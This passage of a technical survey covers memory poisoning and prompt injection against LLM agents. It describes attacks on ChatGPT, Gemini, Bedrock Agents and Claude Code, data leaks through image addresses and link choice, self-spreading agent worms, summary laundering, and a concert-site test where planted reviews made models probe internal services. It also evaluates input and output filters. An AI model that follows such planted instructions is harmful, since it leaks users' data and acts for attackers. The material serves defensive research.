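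The paper's title refers to a mistake that someone investigating the failure could make. A company that sees customer numbers in its reports may conclude that the model is misbehaving and retrain it, which leaves the document in the store. To test this, Ahad and colleagues ran three automated methods for finding the cause of a failure on the logs of 64 poisoned runs. One method identified the model as the cause in all 64 runs, another identified the model in half and the memory in half, and the third classified every run as ambiguous. The abstract's claim that the attribution system confidently blamed the model every time is therefore true of only one method. The study did not test human investigators.

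The underlying point is better supported than the headline claim. An investigator has little reason to suspect the store when the log shows a forbidden output, no alarms and an apparently genuine policy. Ahad and colleagues argue formally that no audit limited to the model can determine whether the model or the store caused the output. An investigator who can change the store can do better by removing documents one at a time and rerunning the task, which identified the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases.

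An origin label helps only if it outlasts the session. FIDES, a defence published in 2025, labels untrusted content but keeps the labels in temporary session data. Ahad and colleagues had FIDES process a document in one session and fetch the same document in the next. The label had disappeared in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101.

### Summaries, trusted tools and false agreement

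A permanent label on the billing guide doesn't carry over to a summary of it. Ahad and colleagues acknowledge that their own defence has this gap, because the store labels an agent's summary of an external document as internal.

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) measured this change separately from any harmful action. In one test with a small model, the attack succeeded in only 8.3% of cases, but the summary rewrote external content into a form with more authority in 99%. A defender who looked only at the attack's success rate would think the memory was nearly safe.

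Compaction is particularly hard to guard. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that a memory manager decides what is worth keeping, so a developer can add a check to that decision. A summariser, however, has to process the whole window, and it loses track of where text came from as it merges it. Every long session needs compaction, even if the agent has no memory feature. The study traced the attack through to real actions by released coding agents, whereas earlier work had mostly examined only the contents of the summary.

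*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for planted memories, describes how text passes from one session to the next with two equations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

In the first equation, U updates the previous memory with the session's record, τₜ, which includes tool results, to produce Mₜ, the memory after session t. In the second, the retrieval step ρ selects the recalled text, cₜ, from the previous memory for the user's new request, xₜ. If the assistant acts on recalled text, its actions become part of the next record and can enter memory again, as the outside address did when the assistant saved its procedure for sending invoices.

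Tools can also hide where text came from. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), an agent blocked content from untrusted sources by giving each source a level of trust. When the same content arrived through a trusted tool that had read it from an untrusted source, the attack's success rate returned to 100%. The rate fell to 0% when the content kept the low trust level of its original source. The paper leaves building such tracking to future work and describes it as harder than deciding how much to believe each source.

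A third difficulty is false agreement. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) summarises Louck's argument that an attacker can fake corroboration. In the office, the rule about invoices might appear in the billing guide, a colleague's note and a finance ticket. An assistant that found the rule in one of these and looked for confirmation would find it in the other two, although all three came from the same stranger. Counting sources therefore helps only if the application can identify which ones are copies.

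### From one assistant to another

In the last two hops, a private note becomes input for other people. Thursday's email, for example, has an address in its copy field. The recipient can't see that the address came from a note, and a log of the tool call may not record this either.

In a scenario from Zenity Labs' *Inside the Agent Stack*, an agent on a company's public website accepts requests for product demonstrations and enters them in the customer database. A former insider still controls one of the agent's tools and uses it to plant an instruction in the agent's memory. The agent then uses a key that only the attacker holds to encrypt the data it writes. This affects anyone who relies on those customer records, whether or not they use the agent.

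Injected text can spread more directly when permissions let one agent write to another's memory. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* reports an April 2026 finding by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group. Amazon's starter toolkit for AgentCore, a platform for running agents, created permissions that let any agent in an account read and alter every other agent's memory. One compromised agent could then plant entries in all the others' memories. Amazon replied that the automatically created permissions "should never be used in a production system".

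Injected text can also contain instructions for a model to copy it. In Morris II, a research demonstration from 2024, an email assistant that read a poisoned email included the same text in emails it sent. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a later attack called Prompt Infection spread through messages that models sent each other directly.

*AgentWorm* (2026) describes Morris II as confined to toy sandboxes and notes that such an attack stops once the assistant no longer retrieves the poisoned email. AgentWorm's own attack spread between instances of OpenClaw and persisted in them, so an infected agent could keep passing it on. This makes self-copying text more plausible in real deployments than it was in 2024, although AgentWorm's attack was a researchers' demonstration.

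*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* also reports that reading can be more dangerous than writing. In conventional security, defenders worry more about write access because a program with read-only access to a file can't damage it. But an assistant that reads a hostile ticket takes the text into its context window and may act on it with any other tool it has. Giving the finance assistant read-only access to tickets would stop it from altering them, but injected text in a ticket could still influence what it does elsewhere.

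### Four demonstrations on commercial products

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, planted memories in ChatGPT and Gemini. He describes the attacks in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* (2024) and *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025). Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025) covers Amazon Bedrock Agents. In 2026, Cisco published an attack on Claude Code called MemoryTrap.

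| Product | Entry point | What it stored | Later effect | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A website or document that the user had it read | An instruction to send the user's conversations to the attacker | New chats leaked messages and replies through the address of an invisible image | OpenAI blocked the leak through images, but websites could still write memories |
| Gemini | An uploaded document | False personal details, including the user's age | Gemini used the false details in its answers | Google rated the likelihood and impact low, and Rehberger recorded no fix |
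| Bedrock Agents | A web page with hidden text | An instruction inside the session summary | A travel assistant sent booking details to an outside server | Amazon recommended existing filters that the test had left off |
| Claude Code | A software package's install script | Attacker's instructions in the memory files | It advised saving a secret key in the project's source code | Anthropic took user memories out of the system prompt |

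None of these responses, as the researchers describe them, added a record of where a memory came from.

In May 2024, Rehberger reported to OpenAI that a website could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and the company closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June he showed that a planted memory could leak conversations, and in September OpenAI fixed the leak in the macOS app. The company had introduced a check on image addresses in December 2023, but only in the web version, so apps released later had the same vulnerability. The September fix blocked one way to send data out, but as long as outside content can write memories, an attacker needs only to find another. Radware's *ZombieAgent* later showed that a shared file could write instructions into ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data before each answer.

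Gemini already had a defence against this, as it generally would not call sensitive tools, including the memory tool, while it processed untrusted content. Rehberger got around this with a document that delayed the save until the user's next reply, like the MPBench commands that wait for the user's agreement. Gemini does show a notice when it saves something, so an attentive user could have noticed the save. Techzine reports that after an earlier attack of this kind, Google restricted how Gemini displays links but did not address the delayed instructions.

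A data store can act as a model's memory even if it isn't called one. In April 2025, the security company Tenable reported that Gemini read the user's search history while composing answers, and that an attacker's text in that history could make Gemini leak saved personal data. Google rolled back the vulnerable model.

In the Bedrock case, the injected text gained authority as it moved from a web page to a session summary and then to the system instructions. At the end of a session, a model summarised the conversation, including the text of any web page the assistant had read. The hidden text was aimed at this summary, so the user saw a normal reply. The model filed the instruction in the summary under an invented topic, and the next session loaded it as part of the system instructions, where it had the same standing as the developer's text. Unit 42 agrees with Amazon that the built-in protections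 can stop this particular attack, though it reports no test with them switched on. Unit 42's parent company sells a competing filter.

In the Claude Code attack, by contrast, the install script wrote the hostile text directly to the memory files, so the model had not read it beforehand and a filter on incoming documents would have had nothing to inspect. In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of those files into its system prompt. The script also changed a setting to turn memory back on if the user had disabled it.

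Anthropic's change lowers the authority of the memory files but does not prevent a script from altering them. Anthropic holds that anything running with the user's permissions may edit the user's memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This argument has some force, because a script with those permissions could do plenty of damage without touching the memory. However, planted advice is harder to notice and can remain after the user removes the package.

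*Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (Help Net Security, 2026), an interview with Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, presents the attack as an example of spread between users and subagents (helper agents that another agent starts). Cisco's own account demonstrates only that the planted text persisted across one user's projects and sessions. It mentions spread to teammates as a possible consequence.

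### Use outside research

The clearest evidence of memory injection in real use comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant promotional memories in AI assistants. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, all of them real businesses rather than criminal groups. Freely available software helps websites add such links.

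Most of the links were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The assistant received the whole prompt as the user's message, so a record of origin would list the user as the source unless it showed that the text came from a link.

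Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many people clicked or how many memories changed, and it says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft says its own Copilot assistant filters known injection patterns, separates user instructions from external content, and lets users see and delete memories. It also says it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours.

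Ahad and colleagues cite the 31 companies as organisations that keep retraining a model while a planted document stays in place, but Microsoft reported that those companies were sending the prompts.

A planted recommendation can still have effects the advertiser did not intend. Microsoft notes that many of the promoted sites have comment sections or forums. If an assistant remembers a whole site as authoritative, it may also trust what strangers post there, so a more hostile attacker could exploit the advertiser's recommendation.

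There is much less evidence of theft or sabotage through planted memories. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that researchers are still the main people demonstrating the technique and that attackers don't yet use it widely. This is one practitioner's assessment, and some attacks may go unreported because companies mistake planted entries for model errors.

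## Screening what enters the model

An input filter is the first chance to stop the stranger's rule about invoices, because the office assistant can't save or act on a rule it never reads. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls a small classifier that screens every tool result the easiest defence to deploy, because it requires no change to the agent or its model. How much an input filter stops depends on its type, the text it screens and how many false alarms the company can tolerate.

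### From a raw document to a decision

A developer can set up input screening in five steps:

1. List every channel through which text reaches the model.
2. Convert the text to a plain, standard form (*normalisation*).
3. Label the text with its source.
4. Score it for signs of injection.
5. Pass it to the model, strip out the suspect part, hold it for a person to review, or block it.

The office assistant's input channels include the employee's messages, fetched passages, tool results, recalled notes, email attachments and the summaries that compaction produces. Vendrell Farreny and colleagues class tool outputs as untrusted input, which is a sensible default because a trusted tool can return text that a stranger wrote.

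Normalisation matters because the same file can present different text to a person, a filter and a model. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recounts that some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their submitted papers as white or tiny text. Text can also contain invisible characters, or characters that look like ordinary letters but have different codes. The developer should extract all the text from a file, decode any encoded passages and convert unusual characters to standard ones. The filter and the model should then receive the same version, because if the filter checks a cleaned copy and the model receives the original, unscreened text may reach the model. Recording that a file contained hidden text is also useful, since an honest supplier has little reason to hide a sentence in an invoice.

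Stripping out web markup also reduces false alarms. In Liu's tests, PIGuard, a small classifier trained to detect injections, flagged 24.6% of harmless software description files with the markup and 5.6% without it.

A source label can also help a filter. Sheltron, another detector, accepts a label for the kind of text it is scoring. When Liu labelled harmless customer-service records as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-alarm rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. Neither change made a weak detector strong. In a second set of tests, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, Sheltron caught fewer injections with the specific label (20.1%) than with the generic one (30.3%).

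In the last step, the application can pass or block the document, strip out the suspect text and give the model the rest, or hold the document so a person can release it. But Liu points out that when a harmless document triggers an alarm, the user loses the task whether the application drops the document or stops to ask a human.

### Why screening the user's message is not enough

A filter on the employee's messages would miss the stranger's rule, which arrives in an email on Monday and in a recalled note on Thursday. The user's messages still need screening because a link can fill in a message for the user, as happened with the promotional links that Microsoft found.

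Developers also can't assume that a filter that works on one channel will work on another. ProtectAI v2, a widely available classifier, flagged 1.2% of harmless business emails in Liu's tests and 0.5% of web pages. But it flagged 30.1% of harmless tool results in one simulated agent environment and 66.9% in another. These tool results contained no instructions. A typical one was a one-line confirmation that a password had changed, and PIGuard, another filter, gave it the highest possible injection score. A developer who tested either filter only on ordinary prose could miss the problem until the assistant started failing at routine tasks.

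### Five kinds of check

| Method | How it works | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Search for listed words or patterns | Almost none | The same idea in other words |
| Trained classifier | A small model scores the text after training on labelled examples | Low | Text unlike its training examples |
| Second language model as judge | An LLM decides whether the text tries to redirect the assistant | An extra model call for each input | Attacks that its prompt doesn't describe |
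| Removal | A model finds and deletes instruction-like text | Extra processing, and sometimes lost content | False facts, which contain no instruction |
| Marking | The application tells the main model which text is data | Almost none | Anything the main model follows despite the marking |

Pattern rules can both miss attacks and flag harmless text. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a set of keyword rules that caught only 3.5% of injections in ordinary test data, with no false alarms. The same rules flagged 22.9% of a collection of harmless prompts on topics related to security. Pattern rules are better at detecting things with a fixed form, such as invisible characters or a known hostile address, than at recognizing what a text means.

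Trained classifiers recognise more variation, but they can also react to a prompt's subject instead of an attack. Shire and Kim's simplest classifier, which adds up weights for individual words, gave high weights to words such as "internal", "guidelines" and "hidden". It gave an injection score of 0.85 out of 1 to a request for help writing a system prompt that would *resist* manipulation. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several models on harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. One model, Granite, flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of prompts with three, while the paper's own model flagged none.

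Classifiers built on the same base model can behave very differently. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), ProtectAI v2 caught only 8% of indirect injections and flagged 4.2% of harmless prompts. A classifier from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

A judge can take the user's request into account, which a simple classifier doesn't. An instruction about invoices looks more suspicious if the employee only asked for a summary. Liu gave two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters the user's request along with each tool result. With false alarms held at 1%, they caught between 54% and 78% of injections in simulated agent tasks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors did. The prompt was worded in terms of actions, and one judge caught only 1% of the injections that tried to change how the assistant answered the user's question. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, changing the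 wording of a judge's prompt raised its detection of indirect injections from 11% to 93%, and its false alarms from 1.4% to 18.9%. Rewording the prompt works much like moving a threshold, except that the developer can't predict how large the effect will be.

Removing only the suspected injection makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user loses a sentence instead of a document. *PromptArmor* (2025) describes a system that prompts an off-the-shelf LLM to check a text for an injection and extract any it finds for deletion. In LongPIBench, a tool called PromptLocate searched for the injected passage after a detector had flagged the document. This cut the attack's success rate on email summaries from 97% to 45%. The detector also flagged 77% of harmless email threads, so in practice PromptLocate would search most harmless mail for something to delete.

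Marking still lets all the text reach the model, so it isn't really a filter. The application can put delimiters around the untrusted text. *PISmith* (2026) describes two other versions, one that puts a warning before the text to ignore any instructions in it and one that repeats the user's request after it. Liu and colleagues tested all three on long email threads, with an attack disguised as a message from someone in authority. The attack succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 90% with delimiters, 98% with the warning and 95% with the repeated request.

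Those results come from a model of 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might follow the markings more reliably, but stronger models are still vulnerable to the attack. On GPT-5.6 without any defence, it succeeded 61% of the time, averaged over four kinds of task. The model gave the attacker's preferred answer 8% of the time by chance. *AgentArmor* (2025) calls defences of this type easy to defeat because they still rely on the model to follow them. Marking adds so little overhead that a developer may as well use it, but it shouldn't count as a layer of screening.

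### How four detectors did against planted memories

Most tests of input filters use text that tries to hijack the current task. Dash and colleagues instead tested four defences on MPBench's memory attacks. PIGuard is a small classifier. DataFilter uses an 8-billion-parameter model to remove suspect content, and CommandSans cleans text with a much smaller model. PromptArmor ran on a 70-billion-parameter model.

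The table groups the attacks into "explicit" ones, which contain a signal such as a command or a repeated claim, and "plausible" ones, which look like ordinary facts, task records or procedures.

| Defence | Attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | Explicit caught | Plausible caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
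| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

PromptArmor had the best balance, but it caught only 42.50% of plausible attacks, compared with 84.44% of explicit ones. The lower figure is the relevant one for the office assistant, because the stranger's rule about invoices is a plausible fact. DataFilter flagged harmless cases more than twice as often as attacks, so in this test a flag from it was evidence that the text was harmless.

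Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining on memory attacks brought no meaningful improvement, and that the weakness is therefore structural. The PromptArmor results clearly support this, since the adapted version caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms. The other two results are mixed. CommandSans improved on every measure, although it still flagged about one harmless case in twelve. PIGuard's detection of plausible attacks rose from 18.34% to 46.66%, but its false alarms increased sixteenfold. This would be expected if planted and genuine facts look alike, because a classifier trained to flag planted facts would also flag more genuine ones.

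### How many alarms are real

A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but harmless documents usually far outnumber planted ones. Suppose the company's assistants process 100,000 documents, of which 100 are planted. The share of alarms that are real is

planted × detection rate / (planted × detection rate + harmless × false alarm rate)

With PromptArmor's rates from MPBench, this gives

100 × 0.6767 / (100 × 0.6767 + 99,900 × 0.01) ≈ 6%

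| | PromptArmor | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents caught | 68 | 38 |
| Planted documents missed | 32 | 62 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 999 | 330 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 6% | 10% |

A larger share of PIGuard's alarms are real, but it misses almost twice as many planted documents as PromptArmor. At two minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 36 hours for PromptArmor's alarms and about 12 for PIGuard's. PromptArmor catches roughly 30 more planted documents but raises about 700 more alarms, or more than 20 for each extra catch. The extra review may be justified for an assistant that can send invoices, but probably isn't for one that only summarises newsletters.

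The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Shire and Kim calculated that 89.3% of one detector's alarms would be real if one input in ten were an injection, but only 7.0% if one in a thousand were. The type of attack matters too. If all 100 planted documents contained plausible content, PromptArmor would catch about 42 of them, and only 4% of its alarms would be real.

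Dash and colleagues report false alarm rates to two decimal places, but the rates are also less certain than that. They are all multiples of one in 300, and some of them can't come from the full set of 2,997 harmless cases, so the test probably used a sample of 300. If so, PromptArmor's 1% represents three false alarms, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The share of alarms that are real would then be about 25% at the lowest rate and about 2% at the highest.

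Human reviewers also have trouble spotting planted facts, so the alarm should show where the document came from and what the employee had asked for. Reviewers who find fifteen harmless documents for every planted one may start releasing flagged documents out of habit.

### Results on one kind of text may not carry over to another

PIGuard flagged 0.33% of harmless cases in MPBench. In Liu's tests, it flagged 29.5% of harmless tool results from AgentDojo, a simulated office, travel, banking and messaging environment. If the company's 100,000 documents resembled the AgentDojo tool results, PIGuard would raise about 29,500 false alarms, compared with 330 at the MPBench rate.

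Liu tested fifteen detectors by replaying the correct tool calls for each task without a language model. The environment contained no attacks at first, so every result was certain to be harmless. Liu then planted attacks, replayed the same calls and labelled any result that changed as injected. The second agent benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA, an older benchmark, places injections in emails, tables and programming answers.

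| Detector | AgentDojo: harmless results flagged | AgentDojo: tasks stopped | AgentDojo: injections caught | τ-bench: injections caught | BIPIA: injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
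| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

The first two columns use each detector's default threshold. For the other three, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless text in that benchmark.

A task usually involves several tool results, and one false alarm is enough to stop it, so PIGuard stopped 59.8% of tasks by flagging 29.5% of results. Detectors that raised many false alarms in one agent benchmark tended to do so in the other, but detection was much less consistent. PIGuard, for example, ranked first in detection on BIPIA and near the bottom on AgentDojo.

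Liu traces this to the form of the training data. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. They also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught those 53 no more often (52.1%) than the nine it had never seen (55.8%). Horizon-Labs's training data contained none of the tested attacks, as far as Liu could check, but it did include documents and tool results with planted instructions.

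The newer detectors' results are encouraging for explicit attacks. They are much weaker evidence about how the detectors would handle the stranger's rule, because AgentDojo's attacks are instructions openly addressed to the model. Dash and colleagues didn't test Horizon-Labs or Wolf Defender on planted memories. On BIPIA, nearly every detector also missed most injected requests for unrelated but harmless tasks. Filters do worse against attackers who adapt to them, so Liu regards even these detection rates as upper bounds.

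A company can run the half of Liu's test that uses harmless inputs on its own assistant by applying the filter to recorded tool results from ordinary work and counting the tasks it would have stopped.

### Choosing a threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and the developer decides how high it must be to trigger an alarm. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts from how well it decides what to block. A detector can rank prompts well and still block too many legitimate ones.

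The best detector that Shire and Kim trained could catch 98.4% of injections in ordinary test data while flagging 1% of harmless inputs. But at the standard threshold of 0.5, it flagged 31% of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public collections. They tried every threshold, and none brought this rate below 10% while keeping the overall accuracy they required. The lowest rate they could reach was about 23%.

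Adjusting the threshold helps with borderline cases, but most of these false alarms weren't borderline. In one training run, 32.1% of the harmless prompts in the wider stress test scored 0.9 or higher. Training on 419 extra harmless examples cut the false alarm rate from 48.13% to 0.10% on prompts that the researchers had written themselves, but only from 31.44% to 31.01% on prompts from public collections. Shire and Kim selected these prompts as a stress test, so an ordinary office would see far fewer false alarms, though the company's IT staff, who often write about system prompts and access rules, might see many.

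A developer can choose a threshold based on the number of false alarms the company can handle. If the assistants process 10,000 documents a day and the staff can review 50 false alarms, the limit is 0.5%. The developer then finds the threshold that flags 0.5% of a sample of the company's own harmless documents, and measures what the filter still catches. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a detection system, similarly sets a single threshold under a fixed cap on false alarms and uses it for every benchmark, so that no result benefits from a threshold chosen for that benchmark.

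### Long documents

Many classifiers read at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly a page of text. Some cut off everything beyond that, so the language model may read twenty pages when the classifier has checked only the first. The usual remedy is to split the document into segments and flag it if any segment looks suspicious. The segments should preferably overlap, so that an instruction isn't split between two of them.

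Splitting multiplies the opportunities for a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless segments and its mistakes are independent, it flags a harmless document of *n* segments with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each segment, a document of 20 segments has an 18% chance of a false alarm. When Liu and colleagues varied the segment size in LongPIBench, smaller segments led to fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, and no detector achieved a good balance at any size.

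On whole email threads in the same benchmark, the original Prompt Guard flagged 1% of harmless threads and missed 98% of attacks. Prompt Guard 2 missed no attacks but flagged 95% of harmless threads, although it had flagged under 1% of harmless tool results in Liu's tests. Length alone can't explain the difference, because at 0.6% per segment, a document of 20 segments would trigger a false alarm only about 11% of the time. The type of text or the way each team ran the detector must also have contributed, which is another reason to test a filter on the documents it will screen.

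### Delay

Vendrell Farreny and colleagues propose measuring the delay a firewall adds at the 95th percentile, which is the response time that 95% of requests stay within. The added delay is that time with the firewall minus the time without it. Their measure covers only the wait until the model begins to respond. An assistant that reads ten tool results during a task may wait for ten checks, so the developer should also time whole tasks. Screening passages in the document store needn't add to this wait, because the company can do it before anyone asks for them.

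A *cascade* saves time by running a fast check on every input and a slower one on only some. *Gate AI* describes such a system, with several classifiers and a deferred second stage of analysis, and claims that the combination has none of its components' blind spots. That is a strong claim, given how often Yang's judges missed the same actions. It makes more sense to send the second stage everything the first would block, along with a share of what it would pass, than to send only inputs with middling scores. Sending only those would save the most time, but many of the false alarms that Shire and Kim found had scores close to the maximum, so the cascade would block those documents without further analysis.

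### When the filter fails

A filter can crash, run out of time or receive a file it can't read. If it *fails open*, the application gives the text to the model unscreened. If it *fails closed*, the application withholds the text until the filter works again.

If the application fails closed on every channel, the employee gets no mail summaries whenever the filter has a fault. If it fails open, it admits any document the filter can't process, and an attacker may cause that failure deliberately through the length or format of what they send. The choice can differ by channel. The office assistant might accept a message the employee typed but hold an attachment from a stranger. It might also read unscreened mail while it can't save notes or send anything. Whatever the choice, the application should record the text as unscreened, because a later check may otherwise treat it as having passed the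 filter.

A filter can fail without producing an error message. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examines detectors that read the main model's internal activations. Updating that model can shift a detector's scores while the threshold stays the same. The paper classes a detector as failing closed if its false alarm rate at least doubles after an update, and as failing open if the rate falls to half or less. A shift in scores that reduces false alarms could also let more attacks through. Rerunning the filter on a fixed set of harmless documents and known attacks after each update would reveal either problem.

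## Screening what leaves the model

If the stranger's rule about invoices gets past every input filter, the company can still stop Thursday's email with an output filter. The filter only has to detect that the assistant is about to send an invoice to an address nobody asked it to use, which it can do without recognising the injection.

### Five kinds of output

The right check depends on what will act on the output.

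| Output | What acts on it | How it can do harm | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The person reading it | False instructions, or data the reader has no right to see | Content and access rights |
| Links and images | A browser or mail program | The web address carries private data out | Permitted addresses |
| Code and markup | A web page, database or command line | The receiving program runs it | Safe display, limited privileges |
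| Tool arguments | Email, files, payments | The wrong recipient, file or amount | Schema, permitted values |
| Network requests | A server inside or outside the company | Data leaves, or an internal service obeys | Block all but named destinations |

Memory writes are outputs too, but they need checks of their own because their effects come in later sessions.

Plain text can do harm even without a link or code. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes a public chatbot that looked up any order number a visitor typed and returned other customers' email addresses and delivery details. The application never checked whether the visitor owned the order. A filter for injected instructions could easily have let the request through as an ordinary question.

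Links and images can leak data through their web addresses. If the model puts private text into an address, the server at that address receives the text with the request. A link leaks the text only when someone clicks it, but many programs load images automatically. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Fixes Data Exfiltration Vulnerability in Azure AI Playground* (2023) reports that Microsoft and Anthropic had already fixed this kind of leak in Bing Chat and Claude.

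Code in a model's output can do harm when another program runs it. DeepSeek's chat page once treated a reply as live web content, so a script in the reply could read the user's login token. The receiving program should prevent this. A chat page should display replies as text, and a database should give read-only access to an assistant that only answers questions. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian point out that parameterised queries aren't enough when the model writes the whole query, because they protect only the values in it.

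A tool call can leak data even if its arguments contain nothing private. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a covert channel in which the attacker can observe whether the assistant calls a tool, so each call, or its absence, can reveal one bit.

A hosted agent may send network requests from machines that the company using it can't monitor. In ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, hidden text in an email made the agent send inbox data to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request came from the provider's side, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might have no trace of it. The company therefore depends on the provider's network rules.

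### A procedure for checking outputs

1. List every program and person that acts on the model's output.
2. Parse the output the way the receiving program will. If the filter and the program disagree about what counts as a link, the program's reading decides what happens.
3. Check the structure: required fields, permitted values, no unexpected extras.
4. Check each destination, and where the application got it.
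5. Check the content for secrets, personal data and breaches of policy.
6. Ask a person about high-impact actions that the rules can't settle.
7. Carry out exactly the version that passed, and log it.

Microsoft distinguishes *deterministic* defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, from *probabilistic* ones, which only make it less likely to succeed. Schemas and destination rules are deterministic, whereas a classifier that looks for confidential content is probabilistic. An attacker may still find a harmful action that a deterministic rule doesn't cover.

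### Stopping Thursday's email

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send a customer, Hartley, its latest invoice. The assistant's tool call contains two recipients and an attachment. Before sending anything, the application checks whether each value came from the employee's request or from Hartley's customer record.

| Field | Source the application can confirm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To: Hartley's billing address | Hartley's customer record | Allowed |
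| Copy: the outside address | None | Stopped |
| Attachment: Hartley's invoice | The employee's request | Allowed |

The other checks would probably have passed this email. The outside address is well formed, so it would pass a schema check. The invoice contains private data, but it is the file the employee asked to send, so a content filter would probably allow the attachment.

The application has to use its own records to work out where each address came from, because the model might repeat the stranger's claim that the address belongs to the accountants. It should also check every recipient field, including blind copies. In a simpler design, the model supplies a customer number instead of an address, and the application looks up the billing address.

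Anthropic's web-fetching tool for Claude applies a similar test to web addresses. Simon Willison, a software developer who catalogues data-theft attacks on AI products, explains that the tool is supposed to open only addresses that the user typed or that a web search returned. Claude can't compose an address of its own, which blocks the common method of stealing private text by adding it to an address.

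In July 2026, Willison described a loophole that Ayush Paul had found. The tool also followed links in pages it had already fetched, so an attacker could put a set of links on a page and learn something from the one Claude chose. A choice among n links reveals up to log₂ n bits. With 26 links, that is about 4.7 bits, enough for one letter. Paul extracted a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links found in fetched pages.

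The office assistant's recipient check needs the same restriction. It can't accept an address just because it appears in the conversation, since the conversation includes the stranger's email. It also can't accept every address in text labelled as a user message, because applications often paste untrusted text into those messages, as Willison pointed out in 2025.

The check is weakest when the task involves the stranger. If the employee asks the assistant to answer the stranger's email, the stranger becomes a legitimate recipient, and the risk then depends on what the answer contains. The application could allow a text reply but require approval for any attachment.

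### Rules that the model can't overrule

The recipient check works even though no filter recognised the injection, because the check doesn't depend on how persuasive the stranger's wording was. Even if the model tries to follow the rule about invoices, it can't send the copy. This holds only if ordinary code outside the model enforces the check.

In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tested what happens when the rule is in the prompt. They built TicketOracle, a demonstration concert site whose assistant has a tool that fetches any web address the model supplies. An administrative service on the same machine holds user records and can delete users. It accepts requests only from that machine, so an outsider can't reach it but the assistant can.

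In four direct attacks, the outsider typed instructions into the chat. In the indirect attack, they planted instructions in a concert review, which the assistant read when another user asked about the concert. The table gives successes out of ten. Only the last column comes from a version of the site whose system prompt listed the permitted addresses, with an instruction to refuse all others.

| Model | Probe a port | Read user records | Change data | Change data, empty response | Planted review, list in prompt |
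|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
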